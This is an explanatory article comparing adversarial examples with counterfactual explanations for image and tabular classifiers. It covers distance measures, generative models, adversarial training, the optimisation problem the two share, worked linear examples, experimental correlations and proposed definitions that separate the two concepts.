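# Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

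## What adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". A small change to the picture can change the class, and researchers study such changes under two names. An adversarial example is an input close to an original one that the classifier labels incorrectly. The correct, or true, label is the class that competent human judges would give the image, where they agree on one. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input with a different prediction, used to explain the original prediction to a person. Adversarial examples come from research on the reliability and security of machine learning, and counterfactual explanations come from research on explaining automated decisions.

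In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) altered a photograph from CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity portraits, in two ways. Their classifier labelled the original "not blond" and both altered copies "blond", with a probability of about 0.99. One copy, which they call an adversarial example, looks the same as the original to a human viewer, and the difference between the two images resembles unstructured noise. The other, which they call a counterfactual, differs from the original in features that a viewer can see and describe. The classifier's output doesn't distinguish the two copies, but only the counterfactual seems to explain the original label, because it shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to label the photograph "blond".

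### Classifiers, gradients and distances

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, has 784 numbers. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152, because each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function $f$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The classifier divides this pixel space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie, and an image has to cross it for the prediction to change.

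The input gradient gives a direction in which to move. For each number in the image, it is the rate at which a chosen score rises when that number rises slightly. Engineers also use gradients to train a network, but in training they hold the images fixed and adjust the network's internal weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Suppose someone wants to push an image into a target class $t$, the class to which the altered image is meant to belong. The simplest procedure is gradient ascent, which takes small steps of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the target score:

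$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \eta \, \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}\left(x^{(i)}\right)$$

The steps continue until the score passes a chosen threshold. In lecture slides on this method, Gerken (2023) shows a portrait whose predicted probability of showing blond hair rises from about 0.01 to about 0.99 with no meaningful change to the picture.

Both ideas require the altered image to stay close to the original, and four measures of closeness are in common use. The table shows each measure for two changes to an MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1: turning a single pixel from black to white, and brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01.

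| Distance | What it measures | One pixel, by 1 | All pixels, by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 1 | 7.84 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 0.28 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 1 | 0.01 |

The single-pixel change is smaller by L0 and L1, while the faint brightening is smaller by L2 and L-infinity. Research on adversarial examples has mostly favoured measures that tolerate many tiny changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using L-infinity. Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on a change that stays below that level at every pixel. Sparse changes can also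 fool a network. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which altering one pixel was enough to get most images misclassified.

None of these distances matches human judgement very well. Rotating a handwritten 7 by a few degrees changes many pixels a great deal, so the L2 distance is large, but a reader sees practically the same 7.

### Realistic images and the models that produce them

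Most points in pixel space look like television static. Researchers therefore commonly assume that realistic images lie in a thin region with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Gerken puts the manifold for MNIST at roughly 30 dimensions, compared with 784 for the full pixel space. Rotating the 7 moves it along the manifold, while adding noise moves it off the manifold, away from realistic images. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, their two copies differ because gradient ascent on the pixels leaves the manifold almost at once, whereas a counterfactual has to stay on it.

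Nobody can write down a formula for the data manifold, so researchers approximate it with a generative model, a network that learns from many example images how to produce new ones. Three kinds appear often in work on counterfactuals.

A variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that a new code drawn from that distribution decodes into a plausible picture, though these pictures tend to be blurry.

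A generative adversarial network, or GAN, dates from 2014 and trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random codes into images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANs can be unstable to train, and they have no built-in way of finding the code that corresponds to a given photograph, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to edit that photograph. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the networks and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

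Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images in many small steps and teaching a network to predict that noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time. To edit a photograph, one can add some noise to it and then steer the removal towards a target class. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as the current standard for this work because they produce high-quality images and train stably.

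Dombrowski and colleagues made their visible edit with another kind of generative model, a normalizing flow, which converts images to codes and back without loss. They ran gradient ascent on the code instead of the pixels. The classifier and target class were the same in both cases.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were evading classifiers before the term "adversarial example" existed. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes a human observer would not notice could make image classifiers mislabel pictures. They tested an assumption common in computer vision, that a network which recognises an image will also recognise every image very close to it. For a given picture and a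 wrong class, they searched for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make the network assign the picture to that class.

The search worked on every image and network they tried, and they named the results "adversarial examples". One figure shows altered photographs that look unchanged, but AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, labels them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, but the network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy on the same kind of digits to zero. A considerable share of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate images, so the flaw could not be an accident of one training run.

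Szegedy and colleagues suggested feeding such examples back into training, and Goodfellow and colleagues made this cheap. They produced each example in a single step that shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Training on these examples cut one network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then stated the general form of what is now known as adversarial training:

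$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss within an allowed set $S$, for instance all changes below a certain L-infinity size. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over the training data. In practice, training alternates between these two steps.

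The result is a robust classifier, whereas a standard classifier is trained for accuracy alone. Robustness was only partial from the start. Under the strongest attacks, the best networks of Mądry and colleagues were still more than 89% accurate on MNIST, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, which matters a good deal in fields like medicine.

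### Counterfactual explanations and the closest possible world

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning through law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote about what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation offers people subject to automated decisions. A description of a network with millions of internal variables is of little use to a bank customer, so they proposed telling the customer how the decision depends on facts about the customer. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan had the income been £45,000. This helps the applicant understand the refusal, and perhaps contest it or apply again with a better chance. The bank does not have to reveal how its model works.

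Philosophers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual conditional, and Wachter and colleagues drew on David Lewis's account of it in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Lewis's opening example is that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. This sentence cannot be checked against the facts, since kangaroos do have tails, so Lewis considered possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On his account, the sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds that are most similar to ours among those where kangaroos have no tails. A world that also has much weaker gravity does not count, because it differs from ours more than the missing tails require.

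Lewis's account then depends on what "similar" means. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis offered some guidance, such as that close worlds should share our laws of nature, but admitted that the vagueness of similarity was the weak spot of his account. Freiesleben also says that counterfactuals have explanatory force because of their link with causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy throwing a rock at a window. Her throw arguably caused the window to break because it would not have broken if she had not thrown the rock. This simple analysis of causation is intuitive, but philosophers now generally consider it inadequate.

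Wachter and colleagues replace possible worlds with lists of input values, and similarity between worlds with distance between lists. They make no claim about causes outside the model. Income matters to the bank's decision in the sense that changing the income figure changes the model's output, whether or not richer applicants are better at repaying.

A poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals even with three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the nearest inputs that would give an average prediction. With the plain squared L2 distance, the counterfactual for one student raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far outside the range of real grades. This distance counted a point of grade average the same as a point on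 the exam, although grades vary much less. When they scaled each variable by its spread, the counterfactual for the same student had a grade average of 2.9 and a much higher exam score. They recommend starting with a scaled L1 distance, which tends to change few variables and so gives explanations that are easy to state.

### Named inputs and pixels

The loan explanation is easy to understand because, as Browne and Swift stress, the inputs already have names. Whatever the search changes in the application, the result is a sentence about income, debts or age, which the applicant can understand even while objecting to it. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and no single pixel value means anything to a viewer. A viewer learns almost nothing from being told that the photograph would have been classified as "blond" if some 49,000 brightness values had each been very slightly different.

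Both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations can be made for data with named features, such as loan applications, and for images. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has, which changes the bank's prediction but not her finances. He compares this with a counterfactual explanation that tells an applicant she needs a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. His image example is a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine. There, a counterfactual changes the lower-left line that distinguishes a six from a five, while an adversarial example is a zero with dots scattered around it that the machine reads as a five.

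Wachter and colleagues described the output of DeepFool, an attack algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, as "a counterfactual by a different name". Searches for adversarial examples and for counterfactuals can solve the same optimisation problem, and researchers still disagree about which definitions would separate the two concepts. But Wachter and colleagues observed that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that a counterfactual has to come from a *possible* world as well as a close one. They did not think counterfactuals could be reliable explanations for images until researchers understood that space better.

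Counterfactual explanations can still be useful for images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, describe a photo booth that rejects a customer's passport-style pictures. An edited picture that the booth would accept could show the customer what to fix, whereas adversarial noise would give no usable feedback. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Dombrowski and colleagues add a case in which every circle in a data set is twice as large as every square, so a classifier may be sorting by size and ignoring shape. Counterfactuals would reveal this by showing the squares growing and the circles shrinking, whereas a map of the most important pixels can only highlight what is already in the picture.

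A counterfactual image is the altered image that a counterfactual method outputs, whether or not it succeeds as an explanation. Researchers now usually judge it by three criteria, which Oueslati and colleagues list as validity (the prediction changes to the target class), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the image stays realistic). An adversarial example can meet the first two. The third is still difficult to meet, even with modern generative models. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares several recent methods on photographs of faces and finds that two of them, DiME and Jeanneret and colleagues' ACE, which both use diffusion models, flip most predictions through faint, low-contrast changes.

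## The optimisation problem the two share

Two of the three criteria for a counterfactual image, validity and proximity, are enough to define the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to an input that changes its prediction. Attack algorithms solve the same problem. Researchers have formulated it in several ways, and the formulation affects which altered input an algorithm finds.

### The constrained form and the penalised form

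The most direct version fixes the prediction and minimises the distance:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = t, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one, and $d$ is a distance such as L1 or L2. $C(x')$ is the class that the classifier predicts for $x'$, and $t$ is the target class. The last condition keeps each of the $n$ numbers in $x'$ between 0 and 1, the range of valid pixel values, so that $x'$ is still an image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) starts from this form to design one of the best-known attacks. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) accepts any change of prediction, so it replaces $C(x') = t$ with $C(x') \neq C(x)$.

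*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation by the same two conditions: the output must change, and the change to the input must be as small as possible. The two fields differ only in how they interpret this minimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the smallest distance the robustness of the classifier at $x$, so a large value is desirable. In work on counterfactuals, it represents the effort a person would need to get another decision, so a small value is better for someone such as a rejected loan applicant.

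A true minimum also guarantees that every input closer to $x$ has the same prediction as $x$. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls a counterfactual with this guarantee "strong", and one that only has a different label "weak". Practical algorithms return weak counterfactuals because most of them are heuristics, so the input they present as the closest possible world is usually close to $x$ but not the closest.

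The requirement that $x'$ be a valid input also matters for tabular data. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the data recorded race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Adversarial attacks usually limit each value to a sensible range, which would have removed the negative numbers but left the fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

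Gradient methods cannot deal with the condition $C(x') = t$ directly, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of which way to move. The penalised form replaces the condition with a loss $\ell$, which shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, and adds it to the distance:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + c \cdot \ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

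The weight $c$ sets how much a wrong prediction counts relative to distance. If $c$ is too small, the best solution leaves the input nearly unchanged. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST digits. Below 0.1 their attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but moved the images further than necessary. They recommend the smallest $c$ that works.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) still gives this form as the typical way to generate counterfactuals, with the distance as one of several possible penalties. The main versions differ as follows.

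| Version | Loss | Distance | What the weight multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues (attack) | Usually cross-entropy, a standard training loss | Squared L2 | The distance |
| Carlini and Wagner (attack) | Lead of the strongest other class over the target, or zero once the target wins | L0, L2 or L-infinity | The loss |
| Wachter and colleagues (counterfactual) | Squared gap between the score and a target score | Scaled L1 recommended | The loss |
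| *Counterfactual Training* (counterfactual) | Usually cross-entropy | Any penalty on $x'$ | The penalty |

Putting the weight on the loss or on the distance does not change which solutions are possible, since multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as dividing the distance by ten. Wachter and colleagues put it on the loss and raise it until the score is close enough to the target, whereas a weight on the distance would have to be lowered.

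### A worked example with a linear score

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how closely the solutions agree. They compared Wachter's method with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack for a classifier with two classes and a single score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. They also assumed that the score is linear near the input:

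$$f(x) = w^\top x + b$$

In the linear score $w^\top x + b$, the list $w$ holds one weight for each input number, $w^\top x$ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and $b$ is a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is $w$. A neural network's score is not linear, but a linear function usually approximates it well over a short enough distance.

In an example with two features, the weights are $w = (3, 4)$ and the original input has a score of −5. The target score is 0, which lies on the decision boundary and corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The squared length of $w$ is $\|w\|^2 = 3^2 + 4^2 = 25$.

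DeepFool takes the shortest straight line to the boundary, which runs along $w$:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w = \frac{5}{25}\,(3, 4) = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

This change has length 1 and raises the score by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, just enough to reach 0.

For Wachter's method, Pawelczyk and colleagues use the squared L2 distance and put the weight, $\lambda$, on the distance. The method then minimises

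$$(w^\top \delta - 5)^2 + \lambda \|\delta\|^2$$

Any movement at right angles to $w$ would add distance without affecting the score, so the best change must be some multiple $a$ of $w$. Substituting $\delta = a w$ gives $(25a - 5)^2 + 25 \lambda a^2$. This is smallest when $a = 5/(\lambda + 25)$, so the solution is

$$\delta = \frac{5}{\lambda + 25}\, w$$

| $\lambda$ | Change | Score afterwards |
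|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 |
| 1 | (0.577, 0.769) | −0.19 |
| 0.01 | (0.5998, 0.7997) | −0.002 |

As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the change approaches DeepFool's (0.6, 0.8). It falls short for any positive $\lambda$ because a squared loss is almost flat near its minimum, so the last small gain in score would reduce the loss by less than the extra distance would add to the objective. The gap between the two solutions is $\lambda/(\lambda + 25)$ here, and it would be larger for an input with a more negative score. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to agree best on inputs close to the decision boundary.

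The Carlini–Wagner loss becomes $\max(0, -2f(x'))$ in this setting, and with the squared L2 distance the solution is $c\,w$, which matches DeepFool's when $c = 5/25 = 0.2$. Pawelczyk and colleagues give this value as the condition for equivalence, but any larger $c$ gives the same solution, because the loss is zero once the score reaches 0 and moving further would only add distance. With this loss, the penalised form can therefore reach the constrained solution exactly at a finite weight.

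The condition for Wachter's method took some correcting. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of the same paper, claimed exact equivalence at one particular value of $\lambda$. Their derivation has to invert the matrix $ww^\top + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and uses the Sherman–Morrison formula:

$$(ww^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\right)$$

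Appendix B.1 of the preprint leaves out the factor $1/\lambda$. In the example this gives a change of $5\lambda w/(\lambda + 25)$, which appears to hit the target exactly at an "optimal" $\lambda$ of $25/24$. At that value, the correct formula gives a change of (0.576, 0.768) and leaves the score at −0.2. The error also makes the optimal $\lambda$ negative whenever $\|w\|^2$ is below 1, as the preprint notes, and a negative weight would reward distance. The published version has the correct formula and states the equivalence as a limit, so the result holds in a slightly weaker form. A smaller inconsistency remains, because the text describes raising $\lambda$ until the score reaches its target, which is correct for Wachter's original formulation but not for the rewritten one, where $\lambda$ has to shrink.

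### What the equivalence leaves out

An input with a score of 0 is on the boundary and has not yet changed class. DeepFool therefore lengthens its final change by 2%, to (0.612, 0.816) in the example, which brings the score to 0.1. Counterfactual methods often aim for a confident prediction. A probability of 0.99, like that of the two "blond" portraits, requires a score of about 4.6. The change is then roughly (1.15, 1.54), which has the same direction as DeepFool's and is nearly twice as long.

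The choice of distance matters more, because it also alters the direction. The table shows the smallest change that brings the example's score to 0 under each of three distances.

| Distance | Smallest change | Its size by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 |
| L2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| L-infinity | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

Minimising L1 distance puts the whole change into the input with the largest weight. Minimising L-infinity distance moves every input by the same amount, as the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues does. Pawelczyk and colleagues used L2 to make the comparison fair. They note that their proof could accommodate the scaling in Wachter's distance, but scaling does not turn L1 into L2, so the theorem doesn't cover Wachter's method with the distance its inventors recommend. Wachter and colleagues complained that none of the standard attack papers used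 an appropriate distance.

A real network's score is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats from the new point until the prediction changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary by dividing that class's shortfall in score by the length of the difference between its gradient and the predicted class's gradient. It then steps towards the nearest boundary.

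Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change, though in practice it finds very small ones. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, the L2 length of the change was on average 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the one-step attack. On MNIST and CIFAR10, DeepFool's changes were also slightly smaller than those of Szegedy and colleagues' method, and it found them many times faster.

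*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) traces the remaining error to the angle at which DeepFool's steps reach the boundary. The smallest change that reaches the boundary must meet it at a right angle. When the boundary curves, DeepFool's steps can arrive at a slant, which means a closer point exists. The paper adds a step that turns the change towards the right angle.

Curved boundaries also produce local minima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. Two searches with the same objective can end in different minima. Wachter and colleagues therefore start each search from several random points and keep the best result. An attacker who needs one small change has no use for the other results, but Wachter and colleagues add that these can serve as a varied set of explanations.

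### Searching the codes of a generative model

Both fields also have methods that change the code of an input in a generative model instead of the input itself. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method from 2020, uses a variational autoencoder. The natural adversarial examples of Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh, from 2018, came from a GAN, with an extra network that finds the code of a given input. With $E$ for the network that finds the code and $G$ for the generator, the attack solves

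$$\min_{z'} \; \|z' - E(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(G(z')) \neq C(x)$$

In C-CHVAE, the new code is $E(x) + \delta$, and the search minimises $\|\delta\|$, the same quantity. The method can also hold protected features of a person fixed during the search. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two objectives are identical if no features are fixed and both methods use the same $E$ and $G$.

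This holds for any classifier, linear or not, but it is nearly true by construction, because the proof assumes that the methods use the same generative model, and the choice of model was the main difference between them. For images, that choice strongly affects how the altered picture looks.

Here too, methods with identical objectives can produce different results. Both try random codes in a region around the original code and widen the region until a prediction changes, so two runs can stop at different places. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between the two outputs by $L(r_1 + r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances the methods moved in the space of codes and $L$ limits how much the generator can magnify a difference between codes. The bound holds because both outputs lie near the same starting point, so it would hold even if the methods had moved in opposite directions.

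### Experiments on tabular data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on three datasets of personal records. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and the decision is whether to release them on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. Every search started from a person with an unfavourable prediction and looked for a change to their record that would make the prediction favourable.

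They compared the changes by rank correlation, which orders the features by how much each method changed them and measures how well the two orders agree. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives average correlations for logistic regression (LR) and the neural network (NN).

| Pair of methods | COMPAS, LR | COMPAS, NN | Adult, LR | Adult, NN | German Credit, LR | German Credit, NN |
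|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Wachter and DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wachter and natural adversarial examples | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

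The first three rows pair an attack with a counterfactual method of the same family: both follow gradients on the inputs, or both search the codes of a generative model. Correlations within families range from 0.88 to 1.00. The paper's summary gives 0.90 to 1.00 because it counts only the best match for each method. Across families, the range is 0.44 to 0.86, including the pairing of C-CHVAE with Carlini–Wagner that the table omits. On these data, agreement between a counterfactual method and an attack depended heavily on whether both searched the same space, and it could be almost perfect when they did.

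Wachter's method was also close to DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on a second measure, how often two methods returned practically the same altered record. For a logistic regression on an artificial data set with two variables, Wachter's method and DeepFool returned the same outputs.

Some of this agreement comes from the experimental design. Every method used the L2 distance, the counterfactual methods could change any feature, and the natural adversarial attack used C-CHVAE's autoencoder instead of a GAN. These are reasonable choices for testing a theorem, but a counterfactual method in real use would normally have to leave a person's age or race unchanged. For logistic regression, the theory predicts a correlation of exactly 1 between the gradient methods, because every solution is a multiple of $w$. The measured values of 0.88 to 0.95 are presumably lower because of practical factors such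 as limits on the allowed values and searches that stopped early.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used tabular data rather than images in all their experiments because they were interested in people who want to overturn a decision. Tabular features are named, so the difference between noise and a meaningful edit does not come up. The theorems about linear scores apply to pixels as much as to incomes, but the correlations don't show how either kind of method changes a photograph.

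### A logical duality between explanations and counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connected the two fields by logic instead of distance. They define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a prediction whatever the other features are, which is different from a counterfactual. A counterexample is a set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no value can be removed without losing the guarantee.

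Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and also has either savings or a guarantor. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

$$\text{approve} = \text{income} \wedge (\text{savings} \vee \text{guarantor})$$

Approval has two explanations, {income = 1, savings = 1} and {income = 1, guarantor = 1}, and two counterexamples, {income = 0} and {savings = 0, guarantor = 0}. Each explanation contradicts each counterexample on at least one feature. For instance, {income = 1, savings = 1} contradicts {savings = 0, guarantor = 0} on savings.

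Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this holds for every classifier that gives each input a single prediction. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, some applicant could match both, and the bank would have to approve and refuse the same application. We can also use the relation to compute one list from the other. In this example, the explanations are the smallest sets that contradict both counterexamples: income must be 1, and either savings or guarantor must be 1 as well.

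Adding a distance links counterexamples to adversarial examples. For an approved applicant who has all three assets, the counterexample {income = 0} requires one change and {savings = 0, guarantor = 0} requires two, so the nearest refused applicant has savings and a guarantor but no steady income. Ignatiev and colleagues show that, in general, choosing the counterexample closest to the input and copying all other values from the input solves the constrained problem. They call the result an adversarial example, though it is equally a counterfactual explanation in Wachter's sense. In their scheme, Wachter's counterfactuals therefore belong with the counterexamples, and "explanation" refers to something else.

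Later work brought the duality closer to counterfactuals by applying it to one input at a time. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) pairs the feature values that suffice for a prediction with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if they were free to vary. For an approved applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor, income and savings together are sufficient, and the contrastive sets are {income} and {savings}. Each contrastive set must include a feature from every sufficient set, because otherwise all the features that guarantee the approval would stay fixed. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from the 2019 one, which concerns the classifier as a whole.

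Ignatiev and colleagues tried their method on very small, simplified images. They trained networks to tell the digits 5 and 6 apart, reduced every MNIST pixel to black or white, and let only a chosen patch of pixels vary (20 pixels for an image of a 5 and 7 for an image of a 6). For the 5, each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself, because keeping it black guaranteed the prediction "5" as long as the pixels outside the patch stayed fixed. A counterexample had to contradict all 20 explanations, so the only one was the image with all 20 pixels turned white, which the network classified as a 6.

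These results are exact, while gradient methods give only good guesses. But exact results take a lot of computation, because the algorithm repeatedly has to solve problems with no known efficient general method, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The restriction to a patch kept the lists manageable.

### What identical objectives establish

Because the objective is shared, many optimisation techniques from attack research can generate counterfactuals directly, as Wachter and colleagues observed. They themselves used a standard optimiser for training networks. The shared objective also means that a counterfactual method of this kind has no built-in protection against returning an adversarial example. If the nearest image across the boundary differs from the original by invisible noise, a search based only on distance and prediction will move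 towards that image. Browne and Swift start from this equivalence and look for the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals in what the changed features mean.

Sharing an objective doesn't make the two concepts the same, because their definitions contain things that the objective lacks. Whether an input is an adversarial example depends on its true label, but the formulas above contain only the classifier's own predictions. The version of GoogLeNet that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked misclassified 31.3% of unaltered test images. Running DeepFool as usual on one of these misclassified images may well correct the mistake, in which case the output is not an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner use the true label, but only to choose a target class that differs from it. If the smallest change really turned a 5 into a 6, their search would still return that image,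 and the label "6" would be correct.

Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations "are tricking their own models". The linear example shows why the objective is not enough to answer this. Suppose the two inputs are an applicant's income and savings, suitably scaled, and the bank's classifier would approve the loan after a change of (0.6, 0.8). If people with the higher figures do repay their loans, the approval is correct and the model has not been tricked. Now suppose the inputs are two facts with no bearing on repayment, such as the number of pets in Freiesleben's example, and the classifier has learned the same weights for them. The calculation gives the same answer, but an applicant who follows the advice gets a loan that the bank should have refused. The altered application is an adversarial example, but it may also be a good explanation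 of the original refusal, since the classifier did rely on the number of pets.

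## Proposed definitions that tell the two apart

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that attacks and counterfactual methods can return nearly identical outputs, so researchers have looked for other ways to distinguish the two concepts. Some base the distinction on the altered input itself, and others on what people use it for. The most precise proposal bases it on whether the new label is correct.

### Unsuitable distances and impossible worlds

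Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images fail as explanations because attack papers use distance measures that favor small changes spread over many variables, and because the resulting images don't seem to come from a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They agree that a change spread over thousands of pixels makes a poor explanation, but argue that concentrating the change is not enough. In the one-pixel attacks of Su and colleagues, a viewer can often see which pixel is different but still can't tell why the label changed. Browne and Swift also argue that adversarial images can belong to possible worlds, since researchers have printed such images and photographed them with low-quality cameras, and classifiers still made mistakes on the photographs. They add that people see edited pictures all the time, so it would be odd to call such pictures impossible.

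The printed images refute the claim about impossible worlds if "impossible" has its usual meaning, since a world in which someone has tampered with a photograph breaks no law of nature. Adversarial images may still be rare without deliberate effort. Browne and Swift accept that noise with these properties is very unlikely to arise by chance. Freiesleben points out that an attack on a digital file may fail once someone prints it, because the paper, colours, viewing angle and camera all affect what the classifier receives. But rarity is a matter of degree and doesn't give a definition.

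### Whether the change means anything to a person

Browne and Swift hold that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, since a list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of incomes and ages. They say the difference is semantic, meaning that it lies in the relation between a sign and what it stands for. An explanation that mentions an applicant's race is informative, even if it only gives the applicant grounds to reject the decision. Explaining the label "building" by the redness of one pixel is useless, because the features people consider relevant to buildings are spread across many pixels.

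They suggest that counterfactuals for images could refer to the network's internal units instead. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the image "car". This only works if such units have stable meanings. Researchers have found a unit that responds to several kinds of sports balls, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no recognisable meaning.

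Freiesleben objects to where the line between meaningful and meaningless inputs is drawn. Ballet and colleagues attacked classifiers of tabular data, where every input has a name, by changing features that experts considered irrelevant to the decision. Conversely, Goyal and colleagues produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without relying on any named internal features.

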